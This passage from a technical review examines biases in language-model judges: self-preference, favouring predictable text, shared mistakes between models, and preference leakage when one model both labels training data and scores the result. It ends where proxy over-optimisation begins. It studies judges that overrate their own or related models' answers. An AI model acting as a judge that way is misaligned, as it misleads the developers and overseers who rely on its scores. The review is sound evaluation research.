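Wataoka and colleagues grouped 33,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena by the difference in perplexity between the two answers, then compared the judge's choices with the human votes in each group. Four of the six open models favoured the more predictable (lower-perplexity) answer more strongly than people did, as did several later Llama models. For most judges, this preference was about as strong whether or not one of the answers was their own. This evidence suggests that judges favour predictable text from any author, and that self-preference is one case of this.

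They could not compute perplexity for GPT-4, the judge with the largest measured bias. GPT-4 agreed with voters 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. The difference, 0.52, is their measure of self-preference. This figure is hard to interpret because the voters preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs. If 5% of votes went to the worse answer by mistake, mistakes would make up over a third of the votes against GPT-4. A perfect judge would disagree with those mistaken votes and score 0.36 on this measure. With 10% mistaken votes, it would score 0.78.

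*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) supports one step of the explanation with a different measure, the model's certainty about the next token. Chat-trained models are more certain when they wrote the preceding text than when another model did. A base model, which has had no chat training, shows no such difference.

### When the model's own answer is better

Neither early study could rule out that the models were right to prefer their own answers. Panickssery and colleagues addressed this indirectly by adding together two models' confidence that their own summaries were better than the other's. For any two models, the sum was more than 1. Two judges that applied the same standard would give exactly 1, so at least one of them must overrate its own summaries. But a poor judge can do this without favouring its own text. Suppose Llama 2's summaries should beat GPT-4's 10% of the time. If Llama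 2 guesses, it gives its own summaries a 50% chance, while an accurate GPT-4 gives its own 90%, and the sum is 1.4.

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used tasks with checkable answers: mathematics problems, multiple-choice knowledge questions and programming. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The researchers then examined the pairs in which exactly one answer was right. They call self-preference legitimate when the judge picks its own right answer and harmful when it picks its own wrong one.

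For the strongest judges, 81–97% of self-preferences were legitimate, with Qwen2.5-72B reaching 97% on mathematics. But when this model's own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time on mathematics and 73% on the knowledge questions. The two mathematics results together imply that the model was seldom wrong, with its own answer the right one in about 96% of pairs. If it had always chosen its own answer, about 96% of its self-preferences would still have been legitimate, so the 97% reflects skill at mathematics more than skill at judging.

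Open-ended requests have no answer key, so Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used a "gold judge" that combines the verdicts of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They define self-preference as the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the gold judge gives them. In a check on 100 AlpacaEval requests, the gold judge agreed with people on 74% of comparisons.

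Some apparent cases of self-preference disappeared when the models' ratings were compared with the gold judge's. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama-3.1-70B, but the gold judge gave them a higher rate, 54.5%. Some bias remained between the smaller chat models. Llama-3.1-8B overrated its own answers by 6.1 points and Qwen2.5-7B by 7.6.

Very small models seemed to favour their own answers much more. Against Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-0.5B overrated its own answers by 41.7 points and Qwen2.5-14B by 2.1. Guessing is again a possible cause. A judge that picks at random chooses its own answers 50% of the time, so if they should win 8% of the time, this method gives a self-preference of 42 points.

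### Judges that cannot find the better answer

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this problem. They took questions on which a judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer, then replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse than the reference. The question is equally hard in both comparisons, but only one of them contains the judge's own text. Let $s_J(a, b)$ be the probability that judge $J$ votes for $a$ over $b$. With $o_J$ for the judge's own answer, $o_K$ for the other model's and $o_R$ for the reference, self-preference is

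$$\mathbb{E}\big[s_J(o_J, o_R) - s_J(o_K, o_R)\big]$$

They applied this control to data and methods from four earlier studies, including those by Panickssery and colleagues and both Chen groups. The table gives some of the results, and its middle columns show how often the judge voted for the worse answer.

| Judge and task | Its own worse answer | Another model's worse answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
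| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54% | 34% | +20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, knowledge questions | 65% | 42% | +23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, knowledge questions | 36% | 35% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, AlpacaEval | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AlpacaEval | 39% | 32% | +7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, AlpacaEval | 22% | 10% | +12 |
| GPT-4, news summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 49% | 67% | −18 |

On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference disappeared, and about half of the individual results remained statistically significant. The smallest Qwen model was guessing, regardless of who had written the answer. GPT-4 voted for its own worse summaries less often than for other models' worse summaries. This is the opposite of what the original study suggested, but it is based on only 59 summaries.

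Results differed widely between judges, with negative results offsetting positive ones in the average. Qwen2.5-72B kept more than a third of its self-preference on mathematics, though it had only 20 wrong answers to test. More self-preference also remained on open-ended tasks, with about a fifth left on AlpacaEval and a third on a test of truthfulness, compared with about 1% on mathematics overall. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger judges voted for worse answers less often on AlpacaEval, but the gap between how often they voted for their own worse answers and for other models' worse answers grew. This qualifies the finding by Chen, Wang and colleagues that larger models have less self-preference.

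The control is imperfect because two answers can both be worse than the reference without being equally bad, and because language models decided which answers were worse on open-ended tasks. Roytburg and colleagues tried matching only models of similar ability, or only answers with the same mistake, and got similar but noisier results.

### Answers of equal quality and answers from relatives

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested models on pairs of answers of similar quality. GPT-5-Chat and Gemini-2.5-Pro scored the answers of 20 other models to 100 AlpacaEval requests from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equal ones from other models, and the researchers measured how often it chose its own in both orders of presentation.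 They then subtracted a baseline, the rate at which the model chose a designated answer when both came from other models.

Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured other models and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest score, at +0.31, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the lowest, at −0.23. The average over all 20 is only about +0.02, but a pipeline that relies on a single judge may have a much larger bias in either direction.

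The baseline cannot remove a judge's general preferences, such as one for long answers, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. Each pair of other models' answers enters the baseline twice, once with each answer as the designated one, so the baseline equals half the rate at which the judge gives a consistent verdict. If LongCat favours long answers and also writes them, its score still counts that as self-preference. The method therefore measures whether a judge's preferences match its own writing, but does not separate a preference for its own text from a preference for features that the text happens to have.

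For comparisons between models from the same developer, the results are mixed:

- *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares each judge's ranking of medical answers with the rankings by a panel of outside judges. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the panel did, and it favoured answers from its own model family by about as much.
- *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports how large judges scored smaller models of their own family, relative to other judges. Gemma gave its relatives a win rate 3.8 points higher and Llama 2.6 points higher, while Qwen's was 2.8 points lower.
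- *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites a study of four open-weight families that found an advantage of 3.4 to 8.4 points for relatives. Its own analysis concerns "AI-AI bias", the tendency of models to choose text by models over text by people. It found no detectable extra preference for text by the same model.

A shared taste for model-written text would escape most of the controls above, because they compare one model's text with another's.

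### Labels that name the author

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed the judge's own prose from the test. Ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. All ten then scored the 300 sets from 1 to 7 without being told which model had chosen each one.

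Kimi K2.6 scored its own sets 1.09 points above other models' sets, but nearly every other judge rated Kimi's sets highly too. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's sets and the strictness of each judge, self-preference averaged 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they left out two judges that gave almost everything the same few scores.

They then added a label to each set, and half of the labels were false. Sets labelled "your own selection" scored 0.43 points higher than sets labelled "another language model", while the true author made no measurable difference. Six judges raised their scores under the first label and lowered them under the second. In a repeat with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.1.

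Panickssery and colleagues had seen a similar effect when they swapped the source labels on summaries. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred the summary labelled as their own, though only on one of the two datasets. But in the medical study, showing the models' names reduced self-preference by about 8%. A name also brings to mind a model's reputation, which may be why its effect differs from that of the word "own".

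Label effects should not arise in an ordinary win-rate test, where the judge compares two answers without being told who wrote them, but they could when a prompt tells a model that it is reviewing its own draft.

Chae and colleagues also see their blind test as evidence against the predictability explanation. The models' selection habits were recognisable enough for a simple classifier to identify the right model out of ten for 51% of the sets, yet judges did not favour their own selections. But the researchers did not measure perplexity, and every model chose from the same ready-made sentences, which removed much of what makes a model's own text predictable to it.

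### Models that make the same mistakes

A judge can also favour another model because the two hold the same false beliefs. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of similarity called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement) to study this. It compares how often two models give the same answer to multiple-choice questions with how often independent models of the same accuracy would:

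$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + \frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{k-1}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed rate of agreement, $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the average probabilities the models give to the correct option, and $k$ is the number of options. Independent models score 0 and perfect agreement scores 1.

For example, if two models each answer 60% of four-option questions correctly, then $c_{\text{exp}} = 0.36 + 0.16/3 = 0.41$. Say they are both right on 45% of questions and both wrong on 25%. If they always choose different answers when both are wrong, they agree on 45% of questions and $\kappa$ is 0.06. If they give the same wrong answer on 15% of questions, they agree on 60% and $\kappa$ is 0.32. Older measures that record only whether each model was right cannot distinguish these cases.

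Goel and colleagues computed this similarity for 9 judges and 39 models on 8,707 hard multiple-choice questions. The models also answered the questions without seeing the options, and the judges marked those answers right or wrong without an answer key. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation could arise because accurate models resemble accurate judges. With the models' accuracy held constant, it fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained significant for all nine judges. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as right and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

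A judge without an answer key probably accepts the mistakes it would have made itself. It can do this without recognising its own text or preferring its style. But the evidence is correlational and comes from questions with one right answer. On open-ended requests, the judge's verdict may depend less on shared beliefs and more on shared tastes.

### What could carry over to a trained policy

A policy trained on a judge's labels is a different model from the judge, unless a model labels its own training data. The experiments above did not train policies on a judge's preference labels and then test whether recognition, predictability or shared errors explained that judge's verdicts. Their results therefore apply only by inference to a judge that also supplied the training labels.

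Self-recognition is the cause of bias least likely to carry over to a judge that supplied the training labels, because the judge did not write the policy's text. Li and colleagues also found, in their work on preference leakage, that judges could hardly identify text from models that had learned from them. Authorship labels cannot cause the bias either if the comparisons are unlabelled.

A bias towards predictable text could pass from the labeller to the trained model through the labels. Suppose the labeller's hidden reward for an answer $y$ is $q(y) + a\,\ell(y)$, where $q(y)$ is the answer's quality and $\ell(y)$ is its average log-probability per token under the labeller, or minus the logarithm of its perplexity. In the policy that DPO aims for, the second term multiplies the answer's probability by $e^{a\,\ell(y)/\beta}$ before rescaling.

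If $a = 1$, $\beta = 0.1$ and one of two equally good answers has a 10% lower perplexity, the labeller prefers that answer only 52.6% of the time, but training multiplies its odds against the other answer by 2.9. The policy moves towards text that the labeller could easily have written, even if the labeller wrote none of the training data. Any judge that also assigns low perplexity to this text then gives the trained policy higher scores. The value of $a$ for current judges is unknown and may be much smaller than 1.

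In the same way, the policy could learn false claims that the labeller accepts. The control used by Roytburg and colleagues doesn't measure this risk, because it subtracts every vote that a judge gives to another model's worse answer, and a trained policy is another model. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B chose other models' wrong answers over right ones 34% of the time. Random errors would pull win rates towards 50%, but votes that went mainly to answers matching the judge's own mistakes would favour a policy that had learned those mistakes. So although 90% of self-preference disappeared under the control, 90% of the evaluator bias in a shared-judge experiment would not necessarily disappear.

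Chen, Wang and colleagues ran an experiment that comes somewhat closer to training. They fine-tuned the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same set of conversations, after which Llama's self-preference fell from 10.5 to 2.1 points and Qwen's from 2.1 to 1.1. The models may have come to write and judge more alike, so that each treated the other's text more like its own. A labeller and its policy might converge similarly. But fine-tuning may also have made the base models better judges, which would reduce the measured bias without any convergence.

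How much this bias affects a win rate depends on the opponent. A judge's bias toward its own model family, or toward model-written text in general, should largely cancel when the policy is compared with the reference policy, since both began as the same model. The same bias would raise the policy's win rate against human-written answers, even before training. Predictable phrasing and errors that the policy picked up from the labels do not cancel against the reference policy, which was not trained on them.

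## Controlled comparisons: the same trained models scored by different judges

Tests on finished answers do not show how training changes a judge's verdicts. To find out, researchers can train a model with help from one language model, then have that language model and others judge the result. If the judge that helped with training reports a higher win rate than a judge that did not, the difference may be bias. Li and colleagues ran the most systematic experiments of this kind in their study of preference leakage, including one in which the judge had supplied only preference labels.

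### Six students and a leakage score

GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-flash and LLaMA-3.3-70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues fine-tuned two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers, producing six students. They started from versions without chat training, because chat training might already have included text by one of the large models. The large models then judged pairs of students built on the same base model, comparing their answers to two sets of open-ended requests, Arena-Hard (500 prompts) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 prompts).

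For a match between the students of models $i$ and $j$, let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to $i$'s student. The preference leakage score measures how far each judge's win rate for its own student lies above the average of the two judges:

$$\text{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W_{ii} - \bar W_i}{\bar W_i} + \frac{W_{jj} - \bar W_j}{\bar W_j}\right], \qquad \bar W_i = \frac{W_{ii} + W_{ij}}{2}, \quad \bar W_j = \frac{W_{jj} + W_{ji}}{2}$$

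With Mistral-7B as the base model, two judges gave these verdicts on AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Judge | GPT-4o's student wins | Gemini's student wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini-1.5 | 36.8% | 63.2% |

GPT-4o's student averages 45.95% across the judges. GPT-4o scores it 9.15 points above that average, a relative increase of 19.9%. Gemini's student averages 54.05%, and Gemini also scores it 9.15 points above average, a relative increase of 16.9%. The leakage score is the mean of the two relative increases, 18.4%.

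If there are no ties, the two students' win rates add up to 100% and the formula simplifies. With $D = W_{ii} - W_{ij}$ for the gap between the judges,

$$\text{PLS} = \frac{D}{4\,\bar W_i\,(1 - \bar W_i)}$$

When the students are evenly matched, the denominator is 1, so the score equals the gap in points. Here the gap is 18.3 points and the score is 18.4%. If both judges are equally biased, each inflates its own student's win rate by about 9 points.

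In a later test, Li and colleagues added Claude-3.5-Sonnet as a fourth judge. These are the scores averaged over the two benchmarks:

| Pair of judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| LLaMA and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and LLaMA | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o and Claude | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| Gemini and Claude | 11.8% | 14.8% |
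| LLaMA and Claude | −3.5% | 0.9% |

Resampling the Arena-Hard prompts showed that chance does not explain the scores for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair or the LLaMA and Gemini pair. The score for the GPT-4o and LLaMA pair was indistinguishable from zero.

### Disagreement between judges is not the same as bias

The simplified formula uses only the average of two judges' ratings and the gap between them, so the score cannot show which judge is right. In the worked case, if people gave GPT-4o's student 55%, all the bias would be Gemini's; if they gave it 37%, all the bias would be GPT-4o's; and if they gave it 20%, both judges would be overrating it.

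An inaccurate judge can also produce a nonzero leakage score. Suppose that $i$'s student should win 70% of the time. Judge $i$ is accurate and reports 70%, while judge $j$ picks at random and reports 50%. The score is then 21%, although neither judge favours its own student. If the better student belonged to the random judge, the score would be −21%. Random errors cannot explain the worked case, however, because the two judges picked different winners, and random errors pull a win rate towards 50% without crossing it.

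The score only loosely tracks a labeller's bias relative to people's preferences, as the cheerful offer of further help shows. Suppose that two labellers each train a policy, as in the earlier example, and that people are indifferent to the offer. If one labeller picks the answer with the offer 70% of the time, the share of its policy's answers that include the offer rises from 50% to 90%. If the other picks it 30% of the time, the share falls from 50% to 10%.

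| Labeller A picks the offer | Labeller B picks the offer | Leakage score | Evaluator bias against the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0% | 8 points for both |
| 70% | 50% | 8% | 8 points for A, none for B |
| 70% | 30% | 32% | 8 points for both |

Labeller A overrates its own policy by the same 8 points in every row. The score varies because it depends on how much the two labellers' preferences differ.

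The near-zero result for GPT-4o and LLaMA could therefore mean either that neither model favours its own student, or that their preferences are so similar that each rates the other's student as highly as its own. The second explanation would fit Hossain and colleagues' finding that leading models from different companies make similar errors.

How much a judge appears to favour its own student depends on which other judge's student it is compared with. If each judge added a fixed bonus to its own student's win rate, the score would be roughly the sum of the two judges' bonuses. The first three Mistral rows would then imply bonuses of about 20 points for Gemini, 4 for GPT-4o and −4 for LLaMA. But Claude's bonus would have to be 7 points when paired with GPT-4o, −8 with Gemini and 0 with LLaMA. The Qwen students produce almost the same contradiction.

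### The DPO experiment: labels only

In the experiments so far, the student models copied text written by the judge. In preference optimisation, the labeller supplies only labels, so this case needs its own test.

Li and colleagues first fine-tuned Mistral-7B on human-written instruction data. They then had GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5 separately choose the better of two answers to each UltraFeedback prompt. They used DPO to train one policy on GPT-4o's labels and another on Gemini's, and each labeller then compared the two policies. For comparison, they also tried a method without any training, in which Mistral's prompt included four of a large model's answers as examples.

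| What the student received from the large model | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answers, for fine-tuning | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Preference labels, for DPO | 7.7% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| Four example answers in the prompt | −4.2% | −1.1% | −2.7% |

Leakage through labels was a little over a fifth of leakage through answers. This is plausible because a label carries at most one bit, while an answer shows the large model's tone, layout and phrasing word by word. An average of 5.2% corresponds to a gap of about 5 points between the two judges, or 2 to 3 points of inflation each if they are equally biased.

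It is less certain that the effect is above zero. Li and colleagues report no significance test for the DPO policies. On Arena-Hard, a score of 7.4% for another pair of judges was significant at the 1% level in their test, so 7.7% is probably more than sampling noise. On AlpacaEval 2.0, if the judges disagree about a quarter of the answers, the 2.7-point gap has a standard error of about 1.8 points, which puts it within two standard errors of zero. Rewording the judge's prompt can also change the scores by about as much as the whole DPO effect. When the researchers reworded it for the fine-tuned students, the scores rose by 3 to 10 points on Arena-Hard and fell by 2 to 3 on AlpacaEval 2.0.

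AlpacaEval 2.0 reduces the influence of answer length on its win rates. Writing long answers is one of the easiest things for a policy to learn from labels, so this adjustment may have removed some of the leakage on that benchmark. Li and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that Arena-Hard's questions are harder.

Several features of the experiment could have kept the DPO figure of 5.2% low. The labelling prompt told the large models to solve each problem themselves first and to ignore the length and order of the answers. A prompt without these instructions might let more of the labeller's own preferences into the labels. The paper also does not give the drift penalty $\beta$ or measure how far the policies moved from their starting point. As the theory section showed, a smaller $\beta$ turns a mild preference in the labels into a strong one in the policy, and nobody has measured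 how the 5.2% figure changes with $\beta$. The choice of GPT-4o and Gemini could instead have kept the figure high, because they had the largest leakage of any pair when the students learned from full answers. Nobody repeated the DPO test with LLaMA or Claude.

The measured bias also depends on what each policy is compared with. Developers usually compare a trained policy with the reference policy or with answers from a dataset, but this experiment compared each policy with one trained on the other labeller's preferences. Any preference that GPT-4o and Gemini share was passed on to both policies and cancelled out of the comparison. Bharadwaj and colleagues found a shared preference for flattery in three commercial models. Evaluator bias could therefore be much larger than the 5% leakage when a trained policy is compared with the reference policy.

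Even 2 or 3 points would matter in some of the experiments described earlier. DIPO beat naive IPO by 1.4 to 3.1 points on dialogue and summaries when the judge had also supplied the correct labels. Leakage would raise both methods' scores, but more for the method that recovered the labeller's preferences more fully.

### What strengthens and weakens leakage

The remaining tests all used students fine-tuned on full answers, mostly Mistral-7B with GPT-4o and Gemini. Leakage fell as the judge became a more distant relative of the model that wrote the training answers:

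| Relation between the writer of the answers and the judge | Average leakage |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| The same family and series (GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo, for example) | 8.9% |
| The same family, older series (GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo, for example) | 2.8% |

In the second row, a new Mistral was trained on answers generated by a fine-tuned Mistral. Nearly all the leakage remained, even though the new model was never trained on the judge's own text. A developer who trains on a public dataset might pass a judge's style to their model this way without knowing it.

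The low figure in the last row may be partly due to weaker judges, whose random errors shrink the gaps between win rates, as shown earlier. Replacing a judge that is right 80% of the time with one that is right 65% of the time would halve the measured leakage even if both had the same preferences.

Smaller students tended to show more leakage. The score fell from 26.8% at 1 billion parameters to 23.4% at 8 billion among LLaMA-3 students, and from 31.8% at 0.6 billion to 25.6% at 14 billion among Qwen-3 students. The trend is uneven, and the Qwen-2.5 students peaked at 35.4% with 3 billion parameters. Li and colleagues suspect that small models mainly learn features that recur in every answer, such as formatting. If the same held for DPO, it would affect experiments like those of Xia and colleagues, whose policies had at most 1.5 billion parameters. Nobody has tested this by running DPO on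 models of different sizes.

Leakage was lowest on mathematics questions and higher on programming and writing. It was also lower where the judges' written reasons cited completeness than where they cited fairness. Developers rely on model judges most for open-ended requests, where leakage is also larger. Leakage rose with the share of answers from the judge's own model, so mixing in other training data reduced it, but there was no threshold below which it disappeared.

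In the rewriting test, Qwen-3-8B rewrote the answers, changing one kind of feature at a time. For GPT-4o and Gemini, removing stylistic features such as tone and sentence rhythm cut leakage from 17.5% to 9.0%, removing formatting cut it to 9.8%, and changing the wording cut it to 11.2%. For LLaMA and Gemini, removing style or formatting cut it from 18.8% to about 14.5%, but changing the wording only cut it to 18.2%. This small drop suggests, at least for that pair, that rewriting by a third model does not reduce leakage simply by making all the answers more alike. The judges probably did not knowingly reward their students, since they could hardly recognise them.

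### What people and public leaderboards add

Li and colleagues also asked three annotators to compare the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions and took the majority vote. The annotators agreed 78.6% of the time on average. The leakage score lacks this comparison with human votes. Relative to the votes, Gemini was the most biased towards its own students, followed by GPT-4o and then LLaMA. This order matches that of the bonuses estimated above from the first three pairs of judges.

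With 100 questions, a human win rate has a standard error of about 5 points, so the human annotation is precise enough to identify a strongly biased judge but not to measure a small bias. It also covers only students trained on full answers. No person compared the two DPO policies, so the experiment closest to the shared-judge case has no human judgments to check the judges against.

The researchers looked for evidence from practice by comparing two public leaderboards. On LMArena, the successor to Chatbot Arena, visitors vote for the better answer, while on AlpacaEval 2.0 a preview version of GPT-4 is the judge. If GPT-4 favours models trained on text from its family, those models should rank higher on AlpacaEval than on LMArena. Three versions of Vicuna, an early open model, ranked 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval on average, and GPT-4 Preview itself ranked one place higher.

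This is thin evidence. An average of 1.33 places amounts to four places in total across three versions of one model, in a list of about 40. Li and colleagues don't report how far unrelated models moved between the two lists, and a shift of one or two places may be ordinary. Vicuna was also trained on conversations that people had shared online, mostly with GPT-3.5. GPT-4 is related to GPT-3.5 but belongs to a different series, and the controlled experiment found leakage of only 2.8% for that relationship.

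### Two earlier cases: Zephyr and a test of AI feedback

Labelling and judging with the same model predates the term preference leakage. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) trained a chat model without human labels. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on dialogues written by GPT-3.5, then trained it with DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 had rated four models' answers to each of 64,000 prompts. For each prompt, they used the highest-rated answer as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. GPT-4 then scored the resulting model on both chat benchmarks they used.

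Tunstall and colleagues' headline result was that Zephyr surpassed Llama2-Chat-70B, a model ten times its size that Meta had trained with extensive human feedback. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, Zephyr scored 7.34 and Llama 6.86. On the original AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares answers with those of an older OpenAI model, Llama was slightly ahead, with 92.7% to Zephyr's 90.6%. Llama also led on three of four tests with answer keys, including 69.8% to 61.4% on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam. Those tests measure knowledge more than conversation, so they don't refute the MT-Bench result. But the claim that Zephyr was the better chat model relied on GPT-4's scores, and GPT-4 had also supplied Zephyr's preference labels. They acknowledged that GPT-4 is known to favour models distilled from it.

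In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) asked how much the feedback step contributes in such pipelines. They distinguished three roles: the teacher writes answers for fine-tuning, the critic labels pairs for DPO, and the evaluator judges the final models. They deliberately used the same model and prompt for the critic and the evaluator, so that the preferences in training would match those in testing. GPT-4 filled both roles in one set of experiments and Claude in another.

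With GPT-3.5 as the teacher, feedback raised most models' win rates by more than 10 points. But fine-tuning on the critic's own answers, without feedback, did as well or better for every base model. When the critic was also the teacher, feedback added little or nothing. Sharma and colleagues concluded that feedback had mostly made up for a weak teacher. They found this surprising because models trained on the evaluator's preferences should have had an advantage when that evaluator judged them.

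The leakage scores suggest the advantage may have gone the other way. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, a judge showed far more bias towards students trained on its answers than towards policies trained on its labels. If the same was true of GPT-4 and Claude here, fine-tuning on the evaluator's answers got the larger boost. GPT-4 also wrote better answers than GPT-3.5, so leakage may not explain the whole result. Scoring Claude's students with GPT-4, and GPT-4's with Claude, would have helped separate the two explanations.

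According to the paper's abstract, gains from AI feedback varied substantially with the evaluation protocol and the critic. The evaluator changed whenever the critic did, so these results don't isolate the evaluator's effect.

### Rescoring with a second judge

In two papers from 2026, a second model scored the same trained policies again, so only the evaluator changed. In *LLM-as-a-Tutor*, Kim, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B by reinforcement learning, with Qwen3-8B scoring its answers against written criteria. Qwen3-8B also compared two of the policy's answers to each prompt and, if it found no difference in quality, added a requirement to make the prompt harder. GPT-5-mini judged the trained policies on three instruction-following benchmarks, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro then judged them again.

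| Policy | Average, GPT-5-mini | Average, DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 49.1 | 52.1 |
| Prompts made harder without regard to the policy | 50.2 | 52.9 |
| Fixed prompts and criteria | 50.5 | 53.5 |
| EVA (rewrites prompts to suit the policy) | 51.0 | 54.2 |
| Criteria adapted to the policy | 51.0 | 54.2 |
| LLM-as-a-Tutor | 52.0 | 55.1 |

DeepSeek scored every policy about 3 points higher than GPT-5-mini did, but the ranking hardly changed. The tutor method led the next best by 0.9 points under one judge and 0.8 under the other, and it was weak only on the InfoBench benchmark under both. The lead is therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of GPT-5-mini.

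The result may still come from a lucky training run, since each policy in the table was trained only once and a second judge scores the same policy. The benchmarks also leave little room for taste because they mostly count how many stated requirements an answer meets. Li and colleagues found more leakage on subjective questions, so two judges might agree less about short stories, for example.

The second judge made more difference in *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University and Tencent's WeChat. In their method, one model reads a set of the policy's answers and writes yes-or-no criteria that separate them, and another model applies the criteria. The policy and the writer of the criteria both start as copies of Qwen3-8B and are trained in turn, while the model that applies the criteria stays fixed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged the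 trained policies first, and GPT-4.1 then judged the same answers. These are win rates:

| Policy | AlpacaEval 2, DeepSeek | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4.1 | Arena-Hard 2, DeepSeek | Arena-Hard 2, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no further training | 38.5% | 22.7% | 9.0% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, no further training | 50.2% | 37.3% | 20.8% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained with a 70B reward model | 35.2% | 23.0% | 10.3% | 3.2% |
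| Qwen3-8B, trained with fixed criteria | 58.5% | 54.1% | 15.7% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained with DynamicRubric | 67.1% | 67.1% | 21.0% | 19.7% |

DynamicRubric came first under both judges, here and on two further benchmarks, but its margins differed widely between judges. On AlpacaEval 2, it improved on the starting model by 29 points under DeepSeek and 44 under GPT-4.1. On Arena-Hard 2, it was level with the untrained Qwen3-32B, a model four times its size, under DeepSeek, but had more than twice that model's win rate under GPT-4.1. Some lower rankings also changed with the judge. The policy trained with fixed criteria ranked below Qwen3-32B on Arena-Hard 2 under DeepSeek and above it under GPT-4.1.

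GPT-4.1 may not be an independent judge in this experiment, because the model that writes the criteria was trained partly on Nectar, a dataset in which GPT-4 ranked the answers. Leakage of GPT-4's preferences through that data would produce larger margins under a judge from the same family. Margins would also be larger if GPT-4.1 were the more accurate judge, since random errors shrink the measured differences between policies. The published scores are not enough to separate these explanations.

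The same researchers have some evidence from people, having trained a larger model with DynamicRubric for WeChat's search service and compared it with the previous model on live traffic. Search volume, time spent and positive user actions all rose significantly, although the company withheld the figures. These measures reflect what keeps people using a service, which is not quite the same as which answer they would judge better. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* warns that checks with other judges do not replace large-scale human validation.

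Neither paper reports how the model that scored answers during training would score the final policies' answers. Without those scores, rescoring only compares two outside judges with each other, so it cannot measure leakage. Scoring the same answers with the training judge would show how much higher its win rates are.

The choice of second judge also determines which biases a check can find. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared the preferences of four judges and found that three favoured longer answers, while the fourth, a reward model called Skywork, did not. If a policy had learned to write at length, replacing one of those three judges with another could leave its win rate unchanged. Its win rate would probably be lower with Skywork as the judge, and human readers would then have to decide how much of the extra length was useful.

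## Simulations: AI annotators in place of people for both training and evaluation

In the DIPO experiments, a language model replaced people as both labeller and judge. Other researchers use the same design to compare many policies without paying anyone for labels. They treat the model's preferences as the truth, which makes the labeller the right judge by definition. Such a simulation is useful if it ranks training methods correctly, even if its win rates are wrong. The ranking is correct if it holds after developers retrain the methods on human labels and ask people to judge the results.

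Many simulations include a third model, the proxy, which may be a reward model or a small judge. It learns to imitate the labeller from a limited set of labels, then scores the policy's answers during training. The gap between the proxy's score for a policy and the score people would give has two parts:

$$S_{\text{proxy}} - S_{\text{people}} = \underbrace{(S_{\text{proxy}} - S_{\text{labeller}})}_{\text{proxy error}} + \underbrace{(S_{\text{labeller}} - S_{\text{people}})}_{\text{evaluator bias}}$$

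A simulation measures the proxy error and assumes that the evaluator bias is zero.

### Over-optimisation of a proxy

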